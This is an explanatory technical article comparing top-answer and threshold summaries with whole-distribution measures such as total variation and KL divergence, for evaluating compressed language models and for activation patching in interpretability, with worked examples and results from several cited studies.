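# Top-answer and threshold summaries versus whole-distribution measures in interpretability and model evaluation

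## Model outputs and the numbers that summarise them

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them or more. Each step therefore produces a very long list of probabilities, which researchers nearly always summarise.

There are two broad ways to summarise a model's outputs. A threshold summary puts each case into a category (top answer, right or wrong, on or off) and then counts the cases in each category. A distributional measure uses all the output probabilities. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

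### From logits to a next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the next-token distribution with the prompt "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about a third of the time. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token (the argmax, or top-1 answer) at every step, so it always picks "all" here.

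The same list can serve as a classifier. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word becomes the label. The label omits the size of the gap between the two probabilities, so it is already a simple threshold summary.

Probabilities are the last stage of the calculation. Just before it, the network produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

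$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2.30, 2.20 and 0, the exponentials are about 10, 9 and 1. These add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Halving the temperature gives roughly 0.55, 0.445 and 0.005. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences but never changes the order. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential grows by the same factor and the factor cancels. Probabilities change only if some logits change more than others, so *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026), which compares different programs running the same model, tracks the spread of the logit changes across the vocabulary.

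### Why researchers want one number

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Much of the work involves finding which internal parts matter for some behaviour. In activation patching, for example, a researcher replaces an internal activation with another value and scores the part by how much some metric $M$ of the output changes. $M$ has to be a single number for practical reasons. Researchers want to rank hundreds of parts, or discard every connection whose score falls below a cut-off, and they can't rank lists of fifty thousand changes without first deciding how to measure the size of a change. Faster methods estimate all the scores at once from the gradient of $M$, and one backward pass gives the gradient of one scalar.

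People who evaluate models also need single numbers, for two purposes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) separates capability metrics, which score a model against the right answers, from distance metrics, which score it against another model. A company that compresses a model to save memory wants the small version to behave like the large one, which is what a distance metric measures. This distinction is independent of the one between thresholds and distributions. Accuracy and flip rate are both threshold summaries, but accuracy is a capability metric and flip rate is a distance metric.

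### Threshold summaries

In case $i$, $p_i$ is the original model's distribution and $q_i$ is the distribution it is compared with, such as that of a compressed copy or of the same model after an intervention. The number of cases is $n$. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{top-1 agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\arg\max p_i = \arg\max q_i]$$

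$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \text{top-1 agreement}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\arg\max q_i = y_i]$$

In the last line, $y_i$ is the correct answer. A token's rank is its position when all tokens are ordered from most to least probable, so accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct answer has rank 1. Wu and Xu's top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ most probable tokens that two outputs have in common. Rank and top-k overlap contain more information than the top answer alone, but they don't show how far apart the tokens' probabilities are.

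Papers define "flip" differently. Dutta and colleagues count only answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, arguing that users may care less about these and that exact matches between models are so rare in free-form tasks that including them would greatly inflate the count. Including them would have raised their flip counts on multiple-choice tests by another 20 to 40%. The flip rate defined above includes every change of top answer, as does the one in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026).

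How much the two models disagree also depends on the text each is given. Felicio uses teacher forcing, which gives both models the same preceding tokens at every position, regardless of what either would have generated. If each model instead continues from its own output, their inputs differ after the first flip, and later disagreements partly reflect that difference.

Two models can agree often simply because both are usually right. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied small "student" networks trained to imitate larger "teachers". They give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second therefore looks like a better imitation of the third than the first does, although neither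 was trained to imitate it. To check for this effect, they test whether a second student, trained the same way from a different teacher, agrees with the first teacher just as often.

The margin is a continuous quantity, the gap between the two leading options, and it indicates how easily the top answer could change. Wu and Xu measure it in logits, while Dutta and colleagues use probability. In the three-token example, it is 0.10 in logits and 0.05 in probability.

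### Measures of chosen tokens

Often a researcher already knows which tokens matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a short prompt in which John and Mary go to a shop and which then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right continuation is "Mary" and the tempting wrong one is "John". With $a$ for the right token and $b$ for the wrong one, three measures are common:

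$$p(a), \qquad \log p(a), \qquad z_a - z_b$$

These are the probability, the log-probability and the logit difference. At temperature 1 the logit difference also equals $\log p(a) - \log p(b)$, since the denominator of the softmax is the same for both tokens and drops out. (Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, belongs to this family too: it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually occurred.)

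Probability, log-probability and logit difference all change smoothly, so they register partial effects even when no rank changes, but they differ in scale. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log-probability changes little when the probability is already near 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises it by only 0.009, while in a two-token vocabulary the logit difference rises by 2.3. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree, partly because a transformer's internal components contribute to it additively, so a contribution of +1 stays +1 whatever the other components do.

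Logit difference ignores every token except the two it compares. If the probabilities of three tokens go from (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.10, 0.09, 0.81), the third token becomes the most likely, but the logit difference between the first two doesn't change. Logit difference can also rise when a crude intervention damages the model and pushes its output towards uniform. This makes a confident wrong answer less likely, which can be mistaken for progress towards the right one.

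There is a case for reporting probabilities alongside logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models handle multiple-choice questions, acknowledges that logits can reveal a component pushing an answer down even when that answer's probability is already near zero. But logit scales differ between models, while probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. Probabilities also help separate a change specific to the answer tokens from a shift across the whole vocabulary.

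### Distributional measures

Total variation is the simplest comparison of two whole distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

It is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn $p$ into $q$, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no token in common). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution:

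$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is also asymmetric, and how much this matters depends on the unlikely tokens. Suppose a copy of the earlier distribution (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) cuts the third token's probability to one in a million and adds the difference to the first. Total variation is 0.05. KL from the original to the copy is about 0.49 nats, mainly because the third token, which the original produces one time in twenty, has a log ratio of log 50,000. KL from the copy to the original is only about 0.05 nats, because it is weighted by the copy's probabilities. If the copy gave the third token a probability of exactly zero, KL from the original to the copy would be infinite, while KL in the other direction would hardly change.

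The choice of direction therefore needs a reason. Felicio puts the uncompressed model first because the question there is how compression changes that model's decisions. This order penalises the compressed copy for ruling out outputs the original might have produced, while the reverse order penalises it for producing outputs the original would have ruled out.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which compares a trained image-generating network with a mathematical formula meant to predict its output, illustrates KL's sensitivity to small probabilities. KL rose quickly as the comparisons got harder, while total variation and top-1 agreement changed more gradually. Where KL was large, the network and the formula still had the same top token in the vast majority of positions.

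One response is to cut off the tail. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which examines compressed models, argues that most of the vocabulary is never sampled and so doesn't affect what a model writes. It therefore keeps only the top $k$ tokens of each distribution and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This cuts storage for a million tokens from roughly 500 gigabytes to under half a gigabyte, but it can make KL infinite again. If a token is in the original's top $k$ but not the copy's, the copy now gives it probability zero, and the calculation needs a special rule for it. Felicio keeps the original's top 64 tokens and groups the rest into one category. In that setting, KL computed over the full vocabulary was typically only 0.3% larger.

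The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. A less common relative, the Hellinger distance, compares square roots of probabilities and stays between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{H}(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p(v)}-\sqrt{q(v)}\right)^2}$$

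Two further quantities describe a single distribution. Entropy measures how spread out it is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The entropy of a model's distribution over tokens is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. Two models can have the same entropy and favour different tokens, because swapping the probabilities of two tokens doesn't change the entropy. Probability mass is the total probability of a chosen set $S$ of outputs, $\sum_{y \in S} p(y)$, such as all outputs that show a certain behaviour.

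### One original and three copies

The table compares the original three-token distribution with three altered copies. Logit difference is the first token's logit minus the second's, and KL divergence is from the original to each copy.

| | Probabilities | Top answer flips? | Logit difference | TV | KL (nats) | JS (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | | 0.11 | | | | 0.86 |
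| Copy A | 0.46, 0.49, 0.05 | yes | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.86 |
| Copy B | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | no | 2.89 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Copy C | 0.54, 0.41, 0.05 | no | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.85 |

Copy A's probabilities have barely changed, but its top answer is different. Copy B keeps the same top answer, so it would count as a perfect match in a flip count, even though its top two tokens were nearly tied before and the top one now has a probability of 90%, with the second close to zero.

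Copy C shows that neither kind of number can stand in for the other. Copies A and C have the same total variation, and their KL agrees to the third decimal, but only A flips, so the size of the divergence does not determine whether the top answer changed. The absence of a flip does not determine the divergence either. B and C both keep the top answer, but B's total variation is ten times C's and its KL is about two hundred times C's. Felicio and Dutta et al. both found that flips and divergence tend to rise together over many positions of real compressed models, but this depends on those models and their typical margins and is not guaranteed by the definitions.

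Which copy is better depends on how the output is used. Under greedy decoding, copy B produces the same token as the original at this step, and copy A produces a different one. Under sampling, the original produces the second token 45% of the time, copy A 49% and copy B 5%, so copy B is the worse imitation.

*Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) opens with a similar case from classification, in which three models predict the same class, two with probability 0.99 and the third with 0.2. Their top-1 disagreement is zero, but the total variation distance between the third model's distribution and either of the others is at least 0.79, the difference between the probabilities they assign to that class.

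Distributional measures do not always outperform top-answer summaries in practice. Schirmer and colleagues used the disagreement between pairs of 19 image classifiers to estimate, without labels, how much accuracy would drop on artificially corrupted pictures. Among 22 kinds of corruption where disagreement on clean and corrupted pictures was strongly correlated, Hellinger distance gave the best estimate for 17. Across all the corruptions of the simpler dataset, including those with weak correlations, top-1 disagreement had the lowest median error, at about 8%, compared with 10% for Hellinger and nearly 20% for a symmetrised KL. However, the same KL measure was among the best for telling corrupted pictures from clean ones.

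So the ranking of the measures changed with the task, even though the models and pictures were the same. A measure that detects change well may still be poor at predicting how many answers will be wrong. Whether to report a flip rate or a KL divergence therefore depends on the claim the researcher wants the number to support.

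## Top-1 agreement and distance between distributions

Compressed models are convenient for comparing flips with divergences, because each has an uncompressed original, and running both models once over the same text yields both measurements. Compression here mostly means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16), or pruning, which sets some weights to zero.

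Felicio measured 802 altered copies of 19 open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on five collections of text: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, a mixture of the two, and two sets based on Wikipedia. The nine kinds of alteration include rounding the weights, pruning, deleting whole layers and adding random noise. For each copy, Felicio averaged flips, total variation and KL over all positions in the text.

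### When the top answer can change

One relation between flips and total variation needs no data. If the top token changes at some position, the total variation there is at least half the original's probability margin. Felicio's proof is short. Call the old top token $i$ and the new one $j$. Since $j$ now leads, $q(j) \ge q(i)$, and therefore

$$p(i) - p(j) \;\le\; [p(i) - q(i)] + [q(j) - p(j)] \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

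The first bracket is the probability that the old top answer lost, and the second is the probability that the new top answer gained. Total variation equals the sum of all losses, and also the sum of all gains, so neither bracket can exceed it. The left side is at least as large as the margin because $j$ originally ranked second at best.

In the three-token example (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), the margin between the top two tokens is 0.05, so the top token can't change until total variation reaches 0.025. Copies A and C both exceed that minimum, with a total variation of 0.04, but the top token changed only in A, because in C probability moved to the token that was already on top. With a margin of 0.90, total variation would have to reach 0.45 before the top token could change.

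For a whole text, the same argument limits the flip rate. If $F(h)$ is the share of positions with a margin below $h$, then

$$\text{flip rate} \;\le\; F(h) + \frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{h}$$

where TV is now the average over positions. If 5% of margins are below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.01, at most 15% of top tokens can change. Real copies stay well below limits of this kind. Felicio's typically reached 16% of the limit.

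Wu and Xu prove a similar condition for logits: the top token can't change if the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes is less than the logit margin. They tested this by running one model, with the same weights, in different software and number formats. Of their 500 questions, 39 had a margin below 0.25. Five 16-bit set-ups each agreed with a 32-bit reference on the top token for more than 98% of questions, and every disagreement was on one of those 39. The top token changed on 7.7% to 23.1% of the 39, depending on the set-up. In a sixth set-up, which rounded intermediate values more often, the logits moved much further, and the top token also changed on a few questions with wide margins.

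Increasing the batch size from 1 to 50 questions changed the top token on 1.0% of the questions, so some disagreement occurs even without compression. Top-1 agreement depends both on how far the logits move and on how often the top two tokens are nearly tied in the text.

### Why flips grow like the square root of KL

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and one logit rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the logit margin changes by $\varepsilon$, total variation is about $\varepsilon/4$ and KL is about $\varepsilon^2/8$. Doubling $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles total variation from 0.025 to 0.05 but quadruples KL from 0.00125 to 0.005 nats.

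This happens with any number of tokens. KL can't fall below zero, so the unchanged model sits at the bottom of a curve, and near its bottom a smooth curve rises with the square of the distance. For a small vector of logit changes $\Delta z$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

where the variance weights each token by its original probability.

Flips grow more slowly. A position flips if its margin is smaller than the shift and the shift goes in the wrong direction. If margins near zero are spread fairly evenly, a shift twice as large reaches twice as many positions. Doubling the shift therefore doubles the flips and quadruples KL, which gives

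$$\text{flip rate} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

with some constant $\kappa$. Felicio fitted the exponent separately for each model and text instead of assuming one half. The averages ran from 0.48 on ordinary Wikipedia text to 0.53 on mathematics problems. The rule works up to about 0.25 nats, which covers 8-bit to 5-bit copies and most 4-bit ones. Above that, flips increase faster than the square root, until at 2 bits nearly every top token changes and there is no more room for growth.

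Flips scale roughly with the square root of KL, so an improvement looks larger when reported as a reduction in KL than as a reduction in flips. For example, a 71% reduction in KL implies a 46% reduction in flips. Felicio tested quantization-aware training, which trains a model with the later rounding in mind. It cut KL to between 0.29 and 0.57 of what ordinary quantization produced, and flips to between 0.55 and 0.77. These flip ratios are close to 0.54 and 0.75, the square roots of the KL ratios.

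Total variation and the flip rate both grow in proportion to the shift, so comparing them requires no square root. Across the 802 copies, the flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means about 3% of top tokens change.

The definitions don't require this, since copy B had a total variation of 0.40 and no flip. For small random shifts, the ratio would be exactly one if only two tokens ever competed for the top rank and margins were evenly spread. In real text, narrow margins are more common than wide ones, which raises the ratio, and some probability moves among tokens that had no chance of ranking first, which lowers it. These effects nearly cancel. Felicio also reproduced the ratio, to within about 4% on average, by adding random noise to the original model's logits, so compression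 seems to behave much like random noise. A deliberate change such as fine-tuning may not, and Felicio warns against assuming that the ratio carries over.

### What averaging over text does to KL

Published KL figures are averages over many tokens, but the chance of a flip at each token scales with the square root of that token's own KL, so the order of averaging and taking the root matters. Suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have an average KL of 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the square roots average 0.1. In the second, 25 tokens have a KL of 0.04 and the rest have a KL of zero, so the square roots average 0.05. The second text should therefore have about half as many flips as the first.

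Felicio measured this effect as the average of the square roots divided by the square root of the average. This ratio is 1 when the divergence is spread evenly, and it would be 0.5 for the second text above. It was 0.75 on ordinary text and 0.38 on mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and the divergence is concentrated in a few. Partly for this reason, the constant $\kappa$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, and the choice of text alone could change it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 for a single model.

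To see how this affects comparisons, Felicio took every pair of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with the smaller divergence had more flips.

| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

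The choice hardly matters within one model and one text. It causes problems when someone compares KL figures from different reports. Taking the square root of the KL at each token before averaging would remove most of these problems, but reports rarely give that average.

Anyone who can run both models on the relevant text can count the flips directly, as Felicio recommends. This takes no more computation than a divergence. Flip counts are less reliable for very small changes because many programs store logits in a 16-bit format too coarse to separate close values. Between 0.15% and 6.21% of greedy steps had an exact tie for first place, and a flip between tied tokens gives almost no information about the copy. Felicio recomputed the logits at higher precision for the analyses that depended on margins.

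### Predictions that failed

Most of these results describe data that Felicio had already collected. Felicio registered predictions in advance for two further tests, and several of those predictions failed.

The first test used Python programs, a new kind of text, with eight of the same 19 models. Two predictions held for all eight: the exponent stayed near one half, and flips per unit of total variation were between 0.98 and 1.05, though the registered range (0.76 to 1.29) was wide enough to make this second prediction an easy test. The three predictions about KL did badly. Predicting $\kappa$ from how unevenly the divergence was spread missed its 15% tolerance in five models, and the per-token ratio of total variation to the square root of KL left its expected range in four. The third prediction, that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a single KL curve, failed in all eight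 models, with one deviation of 43%. That limit was stricter than the claim it was meant to test, since only 38% of the original results would have met it, but the deviations were also much larger than in the original results. Pruned models spread their divergence more evenly across the code than other copies did, so they had more flips than expected from their KL.

The second test used three models from outside the study, including copies that ran on real compression software instead of a simulation. Of 38 such copies, 37 stayed within the earlier range for flips per unit of total variation. But on code the typical ratio dropped to 0.91 for one model and 0.987 for another, both below the registered floor of 0.99. Felicio also used each model's ratio on one text to predict its flips on another. The median errors for the three models were 9.5%, 9.8% and 15.6%, against a registered limit of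 10%. When KL was used instead of total variation, the median errors were 34% to 53%. One flip per unit of total variation is thus a good rule of thumb, but it can be off by 10 or 15% on new material.

Top-1 agreement and total variation are exactly what a user needs for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. The user needs to know how often the large model accepts drafted tokens, regardless of whether it is right. Under greedy decoding, the large model accepts a drafted token only if it matches the large model's own top token, so the acceptance rate is top-1 agreement. Under sampling, the chance of acceptance is exactly one minus the total variation between the two models' distributions. On a working server, total variation predicted greedy acceptance with average errors of 1.1 to 2.4%, while KL divergence had errors of 2.5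 to 5.1% on mathematics and about 18 to 22% on code.

### Flips under unchanged accuracy

For most other uses, people care whether the answers are right, and in 2024 they usually approved a compressed model after checking that its benchmark accuracy was close to the original's. Dutta and colleagues showed that this check can miss many changed answers. They applied six quantization schemes to several models and tested them on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

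Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can balance because wrong answers tend to have smaller probability margins, so they change more often. Otherwise, you would expect more changes from right to wrong. A model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to only one right option. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the largest Llama 2 model had an average probability margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

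Suppose such a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and 30 of those answers become wrong. About 53 of its 400 wrong answers also change, and if a third of those change to the right option, it gains about 18 right answers. About 48 answers have then switched between right and wrong, but accuracy has fallen by only 1.2 points. In practice the gains tend to be larger, because the right option is often the model's second choice.

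Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. If a compressed copy gives some tokens more probability and others less, the average log probability may stay the same. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommended reporting flips and KL divergence, where opposite changes can't cancel out. The two measures ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.981.

The study's evidence that flips damage a model is weaker. On a test of open-ended conversation scored by GPT-4, compression lowered the largest Llama 2 model's score from 7.43 out of 10 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the scheme. Among larger models, more flips on MMLU were associated with larger drops on this test. Some smaller models scored higher after compression, which the study attributes to noise in GPT-4's scoring. The study also describes its own reading of the answers as subjective, and it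 treats flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed.

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues extended the argument from flips to full distributions in *Accuracy is Not Enough* (September 2026). They tested five models on four benchmarks at six levels of precision, for 120 combinations. For each question they recorded the chosen answer and the distribution over the whole vocabulary immediately after the prompt. The table gives their results for two 4-bit formats on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. The uniform format stores all weights at the same precision, while the mixed format keeps more bits for the sensitive parts.

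| Model | Format | Accuracy (original) | Flip rate | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | mixed | 69.2% (68.9%) | 3.43% | 0.136 |
| Teuken-7B | uniform | 68.7% (68.9%) | 4.84% | 0.560 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mixed | 77.1% (77.3%) | 2.72% | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | uniform | 77.2% (77.3%) | 4.08% | 0.215 |
| Mistral-7B | mixed | 77.6% (78.8%) | 3.26% | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B | uniform | 76.9% (78.8%) | 4.08% | 0.030 |

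For Teuken and Llama, accuracy is nearly the same with the two formats, but total variation is about four times higher with the uniform one. The flip rate is also higher with the uniform format, but by a smaller factor. The uniform copies of Llama and Mistral have the same flip rate, 4.08%, but their total variations differ by a factor of seven.

This need not contradict Felicio's near-constant ratio, because the two studies measured different things. Felicio took flips and total variation from the same distribution at the same position. Qamar and colleagues measured total variation at the first token after the prompt, but determined the chosen answer by comparing the average log-probabilities of two complete sentences. A copy might have become more likely to begin with "The" than with "You" without any change in which sentence had the higher average.

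Qamar and colleagues also prove that merging tokens into categories can never increase total variation. If the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "No" go from (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), total variation over the tokens is 0.4. Counting both spellings as the same answer reduces it to zero, because the loss and the gain cancel. Total variation over the vocabulary can therefore be large even when the probability of each answer stays the same. Qamar and colleagues claim only that the measure shows distance from the original, not correctness or safety.

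It also found a case in which perfect agreement was uninformative. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the two smallest models had zero flips at every level of compression, and their accuracy stayed at exactly 62.2%. Their answers never changed because they answered "True" to every question, regardless of its content, and "True" was the correct answer to 62.2% of the questions.

### Disagreement and quality

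A copy can differ from its original and still perform as well or better. In an extreme example from Felicio, two methods of pruning the same model produced the same KL (0.10 nats) and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* examined KL as a guide for choosing among compressed copies of a model. It tested 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, tool use and other skills. Over all copies, KL looked like a good guide to quality. Copies with lower KL generally scored higher, and the rank correlation between KL and average benchmark score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral.

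Most of that correlation came from badly damaged copies. Among the 17 Qwen copies and 16 Devstral copies closest to their originals, which are the ones a user would seriously consider, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. Top-1 agreement did no better, with correlations with quality of 0.70 and 0.86 over all copies but −0.04 and 0.25 among the close ones. The study tested 14 variants of these measures, using longer texts, different averages and text closer to the benchmarks, and none predicted quality among the close copies.

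The reason is that both kinds of measure register a disagreement without registering who was right. For a benchmark of $N$ questions, let the volume $V$ be the number on which exactly one of the two models is right, which is the same as Dutta and colleagues' count of flips. Let the direction $f$ be the share of these on which the copy is the one that is right. Then

$$\text{score of copy} = \text{score of original} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

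Suppose the original gets 700 of 1,000 questions right.

| Copy | Improvements | Regressions | Volume | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0.25 | 68% |
| Y | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Z | 55 | 45 | 100 | 0.55 | 71% |

Copies X and Y disagree with the original equally often and differ by two points. Copy Z disagrees most and scores highest.

Among the close copies in the real data, KL correlated with volume at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but only weakly with direction, at −0.14 and −0.41. When the damaged copies were included again, the correlations with direction strengthened to −0.70 and −0.86. Most changes in a badly damaged model are for the worse, so any measure of distance will reveal the damage.

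The study also compared KL across individual coding problems. For five of the close copies, KL was only 8 to 22% higher on the problems a copy failed than on those it passed. The study then paired one compressed copy with each of five others and looked at the problems that exactly one of the pair solved. The copy with the lower KL was the successful one 42 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A correct program can be written in many ways, so it can differ from the original model's wording and still work, whereas a small error in mathematics can make every later step wrong. This may be why the one clear exception among the close Qwen copies was a visual mathematics test with step-by-step reasoning, where the correlation was still −0.51.

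The zero correlation calls for caution because the cut-offs were chosen so that the correlation below them would not be significant, which makes the result partly true by definition. Repeating the analysis on all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score gave correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. This check avoids the circularity, but those copies differ very little in quality, and benchmark noise makes up more of the difference that remains. When the limit was 97.5%, both correlations became significant again, at −0.55 and −0.47. The study acknowledges that, with about 20 copies in each group, a modest relation could easily go undetected. It was also written by employees of ByteShape, whose own compressed model is among those tested.

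None of this contradicts Dutta and colleagues. The number of changed answers matters to a company that wants a drop-in replacement, since an unexpected improvement is still a change. A user who only wants good answers should care about the benchmark score, and once the obviously damaged copies have been excluded, finding that score requires running the benchmark.

### Agreement between independently trained models

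Much of the agreement between two independently trained models may only reflect that both are usually right. Error consistency, an older measure from vision research, corrects for this by calculating the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that actually occurred. If two models were each right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would match in correctness on 82% of questions (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If they actually matched on 91%, their error consistency would be $(0.91 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.5$.

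Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point to two weaknesses in error consistency. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores probabilities. Two models with outputs (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) count as disagreeing completely, while (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) count as the same. Their replacement, called CAPA, keeps the correction for chance but computes agreement from the probabilities of the answer options $o$:

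$$\mathrm{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_o p_i(o)\,q_i(o)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own distribution. The expected value $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two unrelated models that give the right answer the same average probabilities, $\bar p$ and $\bar q$, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With $k$ options,

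$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p\,\bar q + \frac{(1-\bar p)(1-\bar q)}{k-1}$$

If both averages are 0.7 and there are four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 would then give a CAPA of 0.25. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated models would.

Using probabilities removes the jump at 0.5, but CAPA is still not a distance between distributions. The sum of products is 0.4998 for the nearly identical pair above and slightly higher, 0.5098, for the pair with very different confidence, although total variation is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.48 for the second. Even identical distributions can have a low sum, just as two fair coins match only half the time. CAPA measures how often two models' answers would coincide, which suits a study of shared mistakes but not a check of a compressed copy.

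Goel and colleagues used it to study models that mark other models' work. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this reflects ability, since capable models resemble capable judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as right, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

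A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers also improved more on tasks where the two had been less similar (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Agreement between two strong models is therefore weaker evidence for an answer than agreement between two models whose errors are independent.

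Using the probabilities made less difference to the results than one might expect. Goel and colleagues repeated their main analyses with other similarity measures and found the same trends, though the trends were clearest and least noisy with CAPA. All the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, and the results are correlations. A causal test would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem.

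## Measuring the effect of a change inside the model

Activation patching changes one component of a model at a time to find out which components a behaviour depends on, whereas compression changes the whole model at once. How researchers measure the change in the output can affect which components look important.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The researcher then runs the model three times:

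1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher saves its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component with the value saved from the clean run.

The component might be an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. If the patch moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark. Repeating the patched run for every component gives each one a score.

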